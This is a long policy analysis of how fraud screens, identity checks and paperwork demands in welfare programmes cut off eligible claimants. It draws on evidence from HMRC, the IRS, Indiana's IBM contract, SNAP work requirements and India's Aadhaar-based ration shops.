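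HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a milder procedure. Staff check the payroll records first. The match now includes ferry and rail journeys, and HMRC leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland. Claimants get a month to reply while their payments continue. If they do not reply, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before it decides whether to end the award. It has also cut the evidence it asks for from four items to two and shortened the first form.

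By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. It found nearly half of the closed cases ineligible. That share could rise, because cases where nobody replies take longest to close. Marks reported that the exercise had since become part of normal operations. He expected it to save less than the £350 million HMRC had forecast, and said HMRC was considering a longer travel window, this time with safeguards.

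With an extra month of notice, HMRC could have given all 14,400 eligible families a chance to reply before it stopped their money. This would have cost perhaps 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the 2025 exercise saved. Child Benefit for one child was £27.05 a week in 2026-27, or about £117 a month. Paying that for one more month to all 9,300 ineligible families would have cost about £1.1 million, or nearer £2 million if they all had two children, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

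### Holding money before it goes out

Giving claimants notice before holding their money costs the state more when it makes a single large payment. The average US tax refund was $3,275 in the 2026 filing season, and an impostor who receives one is unlikely to return it. Holding a refund until someone has checked the claim is therefore easier to justify than holding a weekly benefit, but honest claimants still have to wait.

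In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began holding benefit claims made by telephone for three days to check them for signs of fraud. The following month, the news site Nextgov/CFW reported on an internal document showing that the agency had found two claims with a high probability of fraud out of more than 110,000, and that the check had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. The check may also have deterred some thieves from calling. Still, it found very little fraud while delaying everybody, and better accuracy would hardly have helped, because the agency held claims whether or not they were flagged.

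The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, holds only the returns that its filters select. This affects public support because many low-income workers receive the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage subsidy, as part of their refund. When a filter suspects that an identity thief filed a return, the IRS freezes the refund and sends one letter telling the taxpayer to verify her identity online, by telephone or in person. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS, published the results up to mid-April of each year in its *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* and *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026).

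| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns flagged for possible identity theft | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Verified by the taxpayer | 737,000 | 887,000 |
| Released on the IRS's own records | 24,000 | 269,000 |
| Confirmed identity theft | 68,000 | 59,000 |
| Queuing callers who reached a person | 29% | 21% |

The elevenfold rise in releases based on the IRS's own records is good news, because those taxpayers did not have to do anything. The telephone service is very poor. Staff answered 459,000 of the about 2.4 million calls made to the verification line in the 2026 season. More than half of the flagged returns were still unresolved in mid-April. Those unresolved returns probably include most of the real fraud, because thieves have little reason to call, so the small number of confirmed thefts does not mean that nearly all the flags were wrong.

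The reviews for 2025 and 2026 describe the filters' error rates as high without giving a figure. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024) puts the "false detection rate" at over 61% for 2021 and an expected 54% for 2023. The filters' precision was therefore less than 39% in 2021. They selected 4.1 million of the nearly 130 million returns that claimed refunds that year, so their false positive rate, the share of honest filers wrongly flagged, was about 2%. The true share may be higher, because the IRS presumes that a thief filed the return if nobody answers the letter.

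Honest taxpayers who respond to the identity check still have to wait. According to the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, a group of volunteers that advises the IRS, the agency has put the average wait at six weeks and said in one letter that it could take up to nine. A separate filter for false income or tax withholding can then flag a return that has passed the identity check. That filter flagged about 218,000 returns in the 2026 season, and the IRS had cleared 28% of them by 15 April, compared with 42% a year earlier. The IRS generally checks these returns against employers' records, so a taxpayer may have nothing to do except wait.

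### One letter, or two

The Taxpayer Advocate Service tested whether people who don't respond after their refunds are frozen are committing fraud. It found about 88,000 people whose 2020 refunds the IRS had frozen but who looked honest. Among other things, their returns for the following year had raised no suspicion of identity theft, and the tax withholding they claimed was close to what their employers had reported. In December 2023, the Service wrote to a random sample of nearly 4,000 of them to offer help with the identity check, and it sent a second letter about a month later. The other 84,000 received neither letter.

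Of the people sent letters, 7.2% later verified their identities, compared with 3.1% of the others. Before the letters went out, both groups had verified at nearly the same rate, so the letters very likely caused the difference. By the time of the report, 175 people in the sample had received refunds totaling $3.8 million, almost three years late. The effect might have been larger if the office's voicemail had not warned callers that a reply could take four weeks. About 1,100 of the letters were also returned, because the recipients had moved or for other reasons.

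The researchers chose people who were likely to be legitimate, but more than nine in ten did not verify, so these results do not mean that most people who ignore the IRS are honest. But the IRS had treated all these returns as identity theft, and it was wrong about at least 286 people in the sample. The people who verified had a median income of $16,300, compared with $6,700 for those who did not, so the people who can least afford to lose a refund seem to be the least likely to verify.

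The obvious remedy is to send a second letter to taxpayers whose returns are flagged. The IRS did this until late 2020, when it stopped amid paper shortages and a rise in fraudulent returns. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* recommended bringing the letter back. The IRS responded by citing the letters it already sends and the existing ways to verify, and it was still not sending a second letter in 2026.

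### A message instead of a hold

A flag does not have to affect the payment. *Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, 2025) reports a three-week field experiment in 2016 with an unemployment agency in an unnamed US state. It covered 9,833 people who had to report every week whether they had worked, because earnings reduce the benefit. A machine-learning model scored each weekly claim from 1 to 100 for the risk that the claimant was hiding earnings.

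The researchers randomly assigned claimants to a control group or to one of several messages. When a claimant in a message group reported no earnings, she saw a pop-up. One version said that 99 out of 100 people in her county reported their earnings accurately. Others mentioned the effect on other unemployed people, the agency's power to verify earnings or the penalties for fraud. She could then change her answer or leave it. The agency took no action based on the score.

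Across all claimants, the messages raised the share who reported work by about half a percentage point from a base of 4.4%, which could easily be chance. The share doubled from 3.5% to 7.1% among claims with scores above 80, but did not rise significantly among claims with lower scores. This suggests that sending messages only to high-risk claimants would keep most of the benefit while bothering far fewer people. The experiment did not test such a system, because everyone in the message groups saw a message whatever their score.

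The gains were modest. The high-risk group saw the messages 5,440 times and disclosed about $23,000 in extra earnings, which Hauser and colleagues extrapolate to as much as $400,000 a year for the state. They had too few audits to check who was telling the truth, so the experiment measures disclosure rather than fraud. People may also learn to ignore a pop-up they see every week.

A wrongful flag does very little harm when it only triggers a message. Even with a message, about 93% of the high-risk claims reported no work, and many of those claimants were probably telling the truth. They lost a few seconds, whereas the same flags would have cut off their income under California's procedure. An agency can therefore use a very imprecise screen to trigger messages and save holds and suspensions for cases with stronger evidence.

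This result should carry over best to programmes where a real, identifiable person may be tempted to leave something out or may have forgotten it. A parent who has moved abroad and not told HMRC fits that description fairly well. The crime rings that attacked California do not, because a thief using a prisoner's name would dismiss the message.

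## How automated case handling loses eligible people through paperwork

An agency can lose honest claimants without flagging any of them for fraud. If it closes a case whenever a page is missing or a call goes unanswered, every applicant runs a small risk of losing support for a reason unrelated to their eligibility. Tennessee removed many children from its health coverage over unreturned forms. Automation can make such procedural denials more common because it often replaces the caseworker who would have noticed the missing page and asked for it.

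### How small mistakes end claims

To get food assistance from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) in the United States, a household must list its members, income and expenses, send documents to prove them, and complete an interview. It must prove its eligibility again every 6 to 12 months, often with another interview. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which applies queueing theory to SNAP, describes a court case over a call centre and understaffed offices that could not keep up with applications. An applicant who waits on hold for an hour and then has to start her shift misses her interview, just as she would if she had forgotten it.

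Each step may be easy, but there are many of them. Suppose recertification has eight steps and an eligible claimant gets each one right 98% of the time (the numbers are invented). She gets all eight right only 85% of the time, so an agency that closes a case over any mistake loses 15% of its eligible claimants in each round. If it lets people correct one mistake, it loses about 1%. The next table shows how many would lose support at least once over three years.

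| | Recertification every year | Recertification every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any mistake closes the case | 38% | 62% |
| Claimants can correct one mistake | 3% | 6% |

In this example, whether the agency tolerates a single mistake matters far more than how often it asks for paperwork. The table assumes that mistakes occur at random. If they tend to affect the same people repeatedly, as wrongful flags often do, fewer people would lose support than the table shows.

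### Whether hassle puts off the right people

Burdensome requirements, which economists call ordeals, may also do some good, because they can improve targeting if the less needy give up first. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer trace this argument to earlier work that includes a 1982 paper by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose the support is worth 200 and claiming it takes ten hours. Someone who could earn 30 an hour doesn't apply, because his time is worth 300. Someone who could earn only 8 an hour applies, because his time is worth 80. The support goes to the poorer person without the agency having to check anyone's income.

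The argument depends on the ordeal taking everyone about the same time. If the lower earner reads with difficulty, has no printer and must take two buses to the office, claiming might take her 30 hours. Her cost is then 240, and she gives up as well. People under financial strain may also be more likely to put off an unpleasant task whose reward comes later. Some people cannot comply however long they spend. An ordeal may also do little to stop organised fraud, since people who file false claims for a living are probably good at completing forms.

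Henrik Kleven and Wojciech Kopczuk (2011) modelled complexity as a trade-off between two errors. Asking for more proof keeps out more ineligible people, but it also keeps out more eligible ones. As Wu and Meyer summarise the result, the best design may still include a burdensome application if it keeps out enough ineligible people to make up for excluding slightly more eligible ones. Whether a given burden is worth having therefore depends on how many people of each kind it keeps out and how badly they needed the support.

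### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, wanted to modernise a welfare system that he considered full of fraud, errors and poor service. Officials also worried that caseworkers who knew their clients personally might help them cheat. One caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000. But Indiana's food assistance error rates were only slightly above the national average, and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

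Under its $1.3 billion contract, IBM processed applications and recertifications for SNAP, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash welfare programme. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state still made the final decision on each claim. People could now apply online or by telephone, which was meant to be more convenient, but they no longer had a caseworker who knew their circumstances. Software put each task into a queue, and clients spoke to a different operator every time they called.

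The call centres soon fell behind, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. IBM required electronic copies of all records, so clients had to resubmit documents that the old offices had held only on paper. The number of unprocessed or lost documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, and one missing document was enough to get an application refused. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate. The notices that followed never explained the mistake, so clients didn't know what to correct. Some operators recommended refusing applications early to make their own work look more timely, and told the applicants to reapply or appeal.

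Some people had little chance of complying. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, reports that people missed interview calls because they had run out of phone minutes, that there was no Braille version of the application, and that deaf applicants still had to answer a call. One woman missed her recertification interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid and then her food assistance.

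Much of this evidence comes from Indiana's later lawsuit against IBM and from Virginia Eubanks's critical book *Automating Inequality* (2018). The evidence shows how the system lost people, but not how many. Texas had similar problems. In 2007 it cancelled a contract with the consultancy Accenture after a computerised system for children's health insurance wrongly ended thousands of cases in a two-county rollout.

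### Comparing the counties

Indiana switched 12 counties to the new system in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It halted the rollout in January 2009 because the system performed poorly, and ended the contract in December. The 59 counties that had switched, out of 92, had 48% of the state's caseload. The remaining counties, including the one containing Indianapolis, never switched to the system.

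Wu and Meyer used this unfinished rollout to measure the system's effects. They linked the welfare records of nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax records, which show what people earned before the change. Their study came out as a working paper in 2023 and is now listed among the accepted articles forthcoming in *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, so the figures in the final version may differ slightly.

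The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in the others. Suppose enrolment grew from 100 to 120 in the other counties and from 100 to 102 in the automated ones. The estimated effect of automation would be a 15% fall, because 102 is 15% below 120, even though enrolment rose in both groups. Something similar happened in Indiana, where the recession was pushing up food-assistance claims at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have hidden much of the damage.

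The method works only if enrolment in both groups of counties would have followed similar trends without the new system. This was not certain, because the automated counties were poorer and more rural. But food-assistance enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups for the previous 18 years, and unemployment followed similar trends in both after the switch. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, did not change noticeably. A comparison that added counties just across the state border gave nearly the same results. The new system therefore very likely caused most of the fall.

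| | Cash aid (TANF) | Food assistance (SNAP) | Medicaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual time between recertifications | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
| Effect on enrolment after one year | −24% | −15% | −4% |
| Effect on the share of recipients leaving each month (percentage points) | +1.05 | +0.74 | +0.04 |
| Effect on people who had all three programmes before the switch (three-year average) | −11.5% | −4.2% | −0.02% |
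| Gap four years after the system ended | none | −3% | −2% |

Programmes lost more people the more often they asked for proof. Monthly entry rates fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, between 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points. The programmes differed mainly in how many existing recipients they lost. The monthly exit rate rose most in cash aid, while the rise in Medicaid was too small to distinguish from chance.

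The programmes' own demands seem to explain most of why people lost cash aid more often than Medicaid. Cash-aid recipients tend to be poorer than people on Medicaid and might have coped worse with the same burden, so Wu and Meyer looked only at people who had all three benefits before the switch. These people dealt with the same call centres for each benefit, yet they still lost cash aid far more often than Medicaid. How often the programmes make these demands may not fully explain the difference, because hospitals that want their bills paid have a reason to help patients keep Medicaid, while nobody has a similar reason to help with cash aid.

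Two other results suggest that the amount of paperwork mattered. In cash aid, all of the rise in exits came from cases that included an adult, who usually had work and earnings to report. Cases that covered only children had little or no income to verify. Food assistance and Medicaid also fell more in counties with lower unemployment, perhaps because more recipients there had wages to document. If so, strict paperwork requirements can be hardest on people who work.

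Recovery was slow and uneven. The gap in cash aid had closed six years after the first counties switched, probably because time limits had ended aid for most of the original recipients anyway. Food assistance was still 3% lower in the automated counties, though that gap could be due to chance. Medicaid enrolment remained 2% lower four years after the system ended, and nobody has fully explained why.

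The Medicaid result is also the least certain, and the evidence that automation did lasting harm to enrolment is suggestive at best. The main estimates treat each county as a separate piece of evidence, but the state switched whole groups of counties at once. Under a stricter test that allows for this, the early falls in food assistance and cash aid remain significant at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard, but none of the Medicaid results does.

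### Who never got in and who dropped out

The system had opposite effects on targeting at the two stages. After the switch, people who joined food assistance in the automated counties were worse off than new recipients elsewhere. Their earlier incomes were 8.9% lower and their disability rates 6.7% higher than would be expected from the other counties' experience. So the people who stayed away must have been somewhat better off, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. But the people who left food assistance were also worse off than leavers elsewhere. Their earlier incomes were 7.9% lower, their disability rates were 5.1% higher, and they had been receiving support for longer.

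Wu and Meyer argue that the burden removed both the least needy and the most needy. Many of the least needy are new applicants who soon give up. Those who need the support most stay in the programme for years, so they face the burden at recertification. This could explain why earlier studies of SNAP disagreed. In 2019 Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo found that the burden of applying improved targeting among new applicants, while a later study of recertification found the opposite.

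The Indiana figures show that the extra leavers were poorer than the people who usually leave food assistance, but not that they were poorer than the recipients who stayed. The figures therefore do not establish that the system was harder on the neediest than on anyone else. People normally leave because they have found work or a better wage, so a faulty system that also dropped recipients at random would make the average leaver poorer.

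After automation, the average income of people who remained on food assistance fell slightly in the automated counties relative to the other counties. An official who looked only at this average would have concluded that support was better targeted at poorer people, even though long-term recipients were losing their food assistance.

### How many of the lost recipients were eligible

The 15% fall in food assistance probably includes some people who were ineligible. Enrolment records show who left, but not whether they qualified. Audits of randomly chosen cases show that after 2008 the share of food-assistance cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana compared with the rest of the country. Wu and Meyer take this as a sign that the system kept out some ineligible people.

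The audits cannot show how many. They cover the whole state, including the counties that kept their caseworkers, so they do not isolate the effect of the new system. Overpayments also include excess payments to eligible households. The audits examine only active cases, so they leave out people who had already lost their support.

Other evidence suggests that many of the people who left were eligible. Entry to food assistance fell only in the first two quarters after a county switched, then rose slightly above its expected level. Wu and Meyer attribute the rise largely to people returning soon after they had left. Someone the agency drops in March and readmits in May was probably eligible in April too. The leavers' low earlier incomes and long histories of receiving support also suggest that many of them were eligible, although incomes can change.

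A study of recertification interviews offers a better test of whether the people who fail are all ineligible. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) studied SNAP cases in San Francisco, which assigned interview dates at random. A later date left less time to reschedule a missed interview and cut the rate of successful recertification by about 22%. If everyone who failed were ineligible, the date should have made no difference, because it does not change anyone's income.

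Nearly all of those extra failures must have been people who would have passed with an earlier interview date. They lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year, as Homonoff and Somerville reported in an earlier version of their paper. Losses varied widely, because most people rejoined quickly while a quarter stayed off SNAP for more than a year. Those who lost benefits were about as needy as the average participant, so the missed deadline was not directing support towards the poorest. In a 2018 conference paper, Homonoff and Somerville noted that only about half of recipients completed the yearly process. We cannot tell from the interview dates how many of the others who failed were eligible, but hundreds of thousands of people across the country leave SNAP each year while eligible and rejoin within months, according to the American Economic Association (AEA).

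This study concerns an interview deadline, with no fraud screen or machine learning. Indiana is an even less direct test of screening because the state changed so much at once. It moved staff to a private contractor, closed off face-to-face help, demanded new copies of old documents and ran call centres that could not answer the telephone. Nobody can say how much of the 15% came from each change. A well-run online system with the same rules might have lost far fewer people, and adding a fraud check to a working welfare office would be a much smaller change. Indiana's figures are therefore a poor forecast of what a new risk score would do, and are more useful as a warning to agencies that plan to fund new software by cutting the staff who help people fix mistakes.

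### Proving work to keep food assistance

*Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) gives clearer evidence on who leaves a program when an agency demands more proof. It examines SNAP's work requirement. Adults without disabilities or dependent children can receive only three months of food assistance in any three years unless they spend at least 80 hours a month on work, volunteering, training or assigned community service. The government suspended this rule during the recession, and it returned county by county during the 2010s. Cai, Kim and Leung used this uneven return to measure the rule's effects.

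At the time, the rule applied only to people under 50. The researchers therefore compared childless recipients aged 45 to 49 with those aged 50 to 55, who were exempt. They checked how the difference between the two age groups changed in counties where the rule returned, compared with counties in the same state where it remained suspended. This comparison removes the effects of any change that affected everyone in a county, or one age group everywhere. The main analysis covers about 347,000 recent recipients in five states for about 18 months after the rule returned.

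Participation in SNAP fell by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%. Employment did not rise detectably, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 0.2 percentage points. The poorest people were the most likely to leave. Among those who had received the maximum benefit, which goes to people with the lowest incomes, participation fell by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 points among the rest. The average income of the people who remained rose by 4%. Unlike the Indiana figures on leavers, these figures directly compare people who left with people who stayed, and they show that the requirement made targeting worse.

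The size of the loss varies widely between places. A simpler comparison that added four states where the rule returned statewide found a 13% fall, and an earlier study by Colin Gray and colleagues found a 37% fall in Virginia. The 7% estimate is at the low end of those from administrative records.

Not all of these leavers were still entitled to SNAP, because people who work too few hours and have no exemption lose the right to it by law. The records do not show who met the rule but failed to prove it. However, if the requirement had mainly removed people without jobs, the share of participants who had worked in the previous year should have risen. Cai and colleagues found no significant change, so the rule does not seem to have separated workers from non-workers very well.

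Cai and colleagues also tried to work out whether the savings were worth the harm. They argue that people who cannot meet a requirement, or cannot document that they have met it, lose nearly the full value of the support. The usual economic model of an ordeal instead treats people who leave as having decided that the support isn't worth a little extra hassle. In that model, they were already close to giving up and lose almost nothing, so the main burden falls on the people who stay and do the extra paperwork.

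The government saved $7.16 a month per recent recipient. The extra hassle cost those who stayed about $9.07, or $1.27 for every dollar saved. Those who left lost benefits worth about $6.62, after subtracting the value of the time they no longer spent claiming. Together, these costs come to $2.19 per dollar saved. If a dollar for the poorest group counts twice as much as a dollar for anyone else, the figure rises to $3.58.

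The $2.19 depends heavily on how much extra time compliance takes. Cai and colleagues could find no study that had measured this, so they assumed that people who stayed spent two extra hours a month on it, valued at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. With one extra hour, the total would be about $1.56. With none, it would be $0.92, because the government's saving and the leavers' loss are mostly the same money. The calculation also treats everyone who left as unable to comply. If some of them decided complying was not worth the effort, the harm would be smaller.

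The findings matter for current policy because a federal law of July 2025 raised the age limit for SNAP's work requirement to 64 and restricted waivers for areas with few jobs. The Congressional Budget Office expects SNAP's work requirements under the new law to reduce the number of people in the programme by 2.4 million in an average month over the next decade.

The work requirement is a legal condition that applies to everyone in an age group, whereas an automated fraud screen requires documents only from the people it flags. The screen should therefore cause a smaller share of recipients to lose support. But a flagged claimant who has to produce payslips, a lease and a letter from an employer faces much the same task as someone who has to prove 80 hours of work. If the poorest flagged claimants are again the least able to do it, even a screen that flags rich and poor at the same rate would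 take support mainly from the poor.

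## How identity checks and intermediaries cut off real beneficiaries

Food-assistance recipients in Indiana dealt directly with the state or its contractor. Other programmes rely on an intermediary, such as a shopkeeper who hands out grain or a care company that sends a worker to someone's home and then bills the state. Screening can cut off real beneficiaries even when it targets the intermediary, which may pass its losses on to the people it serves. The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India that put fingerprint readers in its ration shops in 2016 and 2017. Jharkhand used an identity check and later a fixed formula, with no risk score or machine learning.

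### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised food through more than 527,000 ration shops run by licensed dealers. Eligible households can buy 5 kg of grain per member each month at 80% to 90% below the market price. In early 2017 the average Jharkhand household's monthly entitlement was worth 595 rupees (about $9), or 14% of the rural poverty line. This price gap gives dealers an incentive to sell the grain on the open market instead. Leakage is the part of a programme's spending that does not reach the intended recipients. One estimate put it at 44% of Jharkhand's grain in 2011-12.

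Before the reform, anyone named on a household's paper ration card could collect its grain, and sometimes a neighbour collected it instead. The new system used Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which is linked to a person's fingerprints. The dealer typed the ration card number into a machine, which listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were on file for that card. He selected the person at the counter, who put a finger on the scanner, and the machine compared the print with the national database. After three failed attempts, the person could ask for a one-time code by text message. The dealer then entered the amount of grain sold, and the machine printed a receipt. About a fifth of the shops had poor connections, and their machines could store prints without checking them on the spot.

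A household with no linked number could not use the scanner, because no name came up on the screen. Jharkhand also had no effective manual override to let staff serve real beneficiaries who failed the electronic check.

### What the fingerprint check achieved

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested the system by working with the state to introduce the machines in random order across 132 sub-districts. The first 87 began to receive them in August 2016, and the other 45 waited until the following spring. The economists combined government records of the grain sent to shops with repeated interviews of 3,840 beneficiaries, so they could tell whether a fall in spending came from less leakage or from beneficiaries receiving less food.

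In the first three months of 2017, the machines did not save the government any money. The value of the grain it sent out rose by about 2%, and leakage did not fall. The average household received about as much as before, but the share that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points. This implies that nearly 300,000 people lost their grain, although the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The harm is clearer among the 23% of households that had no linked Aadhaar number before the rollout. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, an increase of about half. These households were also poorer and less educated than the rest. Households that could still buy grain made more wasted trips, and their average cost of collecting it rose by 17%.

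Fingerprint checks did little to reduce leakage, partly because impostors were rare. At most 3% of ration cards belonged to "ghosts", or nonexistent households. Leakage was about 20% of the value sent out, and most of it involved real households that had tried and failed to collect their grain, or had not expected to succeed. The state also kept sending each shop its full allocation whatever the machine recorded, so a dealer who turned someone away could keep that person's grain. Some dealers falsely told customers that a scan had failed, according to Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, economists who had surveyed households in Jharkhand.

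That survey put exclusion much higher, at as high as 20% where shops required a fingerprint for every sale, according to Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude*. The gap between the two results may be smaller than it looks. About 15% of households received nothing in a typical month even where shops did not yet have the machines, so many of the people in the 20% might have gone without anyway.

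The main problem was missing links between ration cards and Aadhaar numbers. Scanning faces instead of fingerprints would help people with worn fingertips, but not households with no linked number. Poor phone signal, which critics had expected to be a serious problem, did not make the results noticeably worse.

The state also treated a missing link as a sign that a card was fake. Between October 2016 and May 2018, it deleted about 144,000 cards in the study area, 6% of the total. This included 36% of unlinked cards and 2% of linked ones. Of the deleted cards, 88% belonged to real households, so only about 12% were fake. A few of the real households may have been ineligible, but Drèze and colleagues think they were a small minority, since most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

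### Cutting the shops' grain

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much rice and wheat to send each shop, a reform it called reconciliation. The state worked out how much grain a shop needed, subtracted what the shop should still have had in stock, and sent the difference.

Suppose a shop receives the 1,000 kg of grain it needs each month but records sales of only 900 kg (this ignores claims carried over from the previous month). After ten months it has 1,000 kg left on paper, so the state sends it nothing for the next month. This works well if the grain is in the storeroom, but if the dealer has already sold it on the open market, the shop has none for its customers.

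Jharkhand counted each shop's undistributed grain from the first day the shop had a machine. Shops in the sub-districts that got machines first had up to 11 months of records and an average of 7,715 kg of undistributed grain on paper, roughly a month's supply. Shops in the other sub-districts had two months of records and an average of 3,346 kg.

Reconciliation started everywhere at once, leaving no places without it for comparison, so Muralidharan and colleagues used an event study, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far results depart from it once a reform begins. Deliveries of rice and wheat dropped sharply in July, but deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state had left out of the reform, did not.

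| | Shops with two months of records | Shops with 11 months of records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in value of grain sent, first month | 19% | 37% |
| Share of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 22% | 34% |
| Fall in value of grain sent, four-month average | 9% | 17% |
| Share of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 34% | 49% |
| Rise in share of people receiving nothing, first month (percentage points) | 4.3 | 13 |

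In the areas with longer records, the state sent 182 rupees less grain per ration card in July and households received 62 rupees less, so leakage fell by 120 rupees. An official who looked only at the budget would have counted all 182 rupees as prevented leakage, and Muralidharan and colleagues report that officials often did treat lower deliveries this way.

Between 1.2 and 1.7 million more people than usual received no grain that month. The range reflects uncertainty about when districts outside the experiment received their machines. Including those who lost access because of the fingerprint check, 1.5 to 2 million people went without grain at some point, or 10% to 13% of beneficiaries in the part of the state the sample represents.

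### Why shopkeepers passed the loss on

A dealer whose delivery fell short could use up old stock, buy grain at the market price with his own money or give his customers less. Muralidharan and colleagues heard of no dealer who bought grain. Customers could not easily punish a dealer who gave them less, because the state assigned each household to one shop and people rarely used the formal complaints procedure. Dealers also had income to protect, since those with machines were already reporting 18% lower profits than those without before reconciliation began. Dealers with machines also expected the going bribe for a dealer's licence to be 72% lower, although only a minority answered that question.

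The fingerprint records did not prevent this, because a fingerprint shows which customer was in the shop but not how much grain she took home. Reconciliation even gave the customer a reason to help the dealer overstate sales, because the more grain they recorded as sold this month, the more the state would send next month. If she refused to confirm an inflated sale, there might be less grain for both of them to share. Survey answers and transaction records show that people signed for more grain than they received.

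The new rule also discouraged dealers from helping people whom the scanner rejected. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow whose fingerprints are too rough to read. Before reconciliation, the dealer could give her rice anyway, because his next delivery would be full regardless. Afterwards, the state would count any rice he gave her without a scan as still in his stock and deduct it from a later delivery.

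Much of the harm may have come from charging dealers for old grain. Because the random rollout had left some shops with much larger balances than others, Muralidharan and colleagues could estimate what would have happened if every shop had started at zero. They predict that this "clean slate" would have removed 77% of leakage without reducing what the average beneficiary received. This seems plausible, since a dealer cannot give out grain that he sold months ago. But the estimate extrapolates beyond most of the data, because only 15% of shops had balances below a tenth of a month's entitlement. It also holds only if having a machine for longer affected the results solely through these balances. And even if the average did not fall, people such as the widow would still fail the scan.

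### The dispute over the leakage result

In articles for the public, Muralidharan and colleagues wrote that leakage "did go down". Drèze and colleagues called these summaries misleading in September 2020, because readers could easily think that the randomised experiment had found the fall. The experiment covered only the fingerprint check and found no fall in leakage. One newspaper article also did not mention that the state had suspended reconciliation after four months. The summaries used the first-month figures, in which beneficiaries bore about a third of the cut, instead of the four-month average, in which they bore about half.

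The critics also questioned what the fall in leakage meant. The study measures leakage as the difference between the grain the state sends to the shops and the grain households receive. If a dealer hands out old stock during a month with a small delivery, measured leakage falls, but the dealer can hand out that stock only once. Drèze and colleagues therefore interpreted the fall as a temporary recovery of past leakage that greatly harmed cardholders.

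In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have made clear which results came from the experiment. They stood by the fall in leakage because nobody had offered another explanation for a sudden drop that affected only rice and wheat, and because their critics had accepted the evidence of harm to beneficiaries, which came from the same method. They also defended the first-month figures, arguing that the state enforced its own rules less strictly later, as complaints grew. By then, the records of many shops showed negative stocks, which is impossible.

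In a final comment, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said their main concern was the lack of evidence for a lasting reduction in leakage. They are right, because the state suspended reconciliation in November 2017 and brought it back the following August, after the surveys had ended. The study gives good evidence that reconciliation reduced measured leakage for a short time and took food from many people who were entitled to it, but it does not show what a permanent system would do.

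### Andhra Pradesh pays people who have no card

Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, had much better results with a similar technology. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Building State Capacity*, studied its "smartcards" in a randomised rollout across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people. The cards covered pensions and a public programme that guarantees rural households paid work. Most cards held the owner's fingerprints on a chip, so a portable reader could check them without a connection to a central database. Women hired from the villages handed out the cash, which saved workers a trip to the post office.

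The state moved a village to the new system once at least 40% of its beneficiaries had enrolled, but it kept paying those who had not. Payments also continued when a fingerprint did not match or a reader broke. After two years, people with cards were receiving only about half of all payments in the sub-districts that adopted the system first.

Leakage in the work programme still fell by 10.8 percentage points, or about a third. Government spending did not change, so the money went to workers, whose households earned 24% more from the programme. Workers also received their wages ten days sooner. Access did not suffer, as the share of households that had worked in the programme rose from 42% to about 49%. At least 90% of people who had used the new system preferred it to the old one, whereas only 44% of those surveyed in Jharkhand had a favourable opinion of the reform there.

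Manual overrides cannot explain all of these differences. Officials in Andhra Pradesh had been claiming wages in the names of people who had not worked, which a fingerprint check is good at stopping, whereas most of the grain stolen in Jharkhand belonged to real customers. Andhra Pradesh also brought payments closer to people's homes and explicitly aimed to improve service, while Jharkhand mainly wanted to save money. Still, the smartcard results show that an agency can reduce theft substantially without cutting off everyone who fails the check or has yet to enrol.

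An override has to work in practice, though. A critic writing in The News Minute reported that in Andhra Pradesh's ration shops, which are separate from the smartcard programme, the number of cards on the official override list stayed the same for 16 months even when the number of failed scans changed. If so, many people who failed the scan probably never reached the official who was supposed to help them. An agency can look for this problem by comparing failed checks with completed overrides every month.

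### Minnesota holds every payment

Screening companies that provide a public service can also affect the people they serve. Minnesota's Medicaid programme pays companies to care for disabled people at home, drive patients to appointments and treat autistic children. Some of these services had serious fraud, and the state closed one. A former federal prosecutor said he suspected that at least $9 billion paid for 14 "high-risk" services since 2018 was fraudulent.

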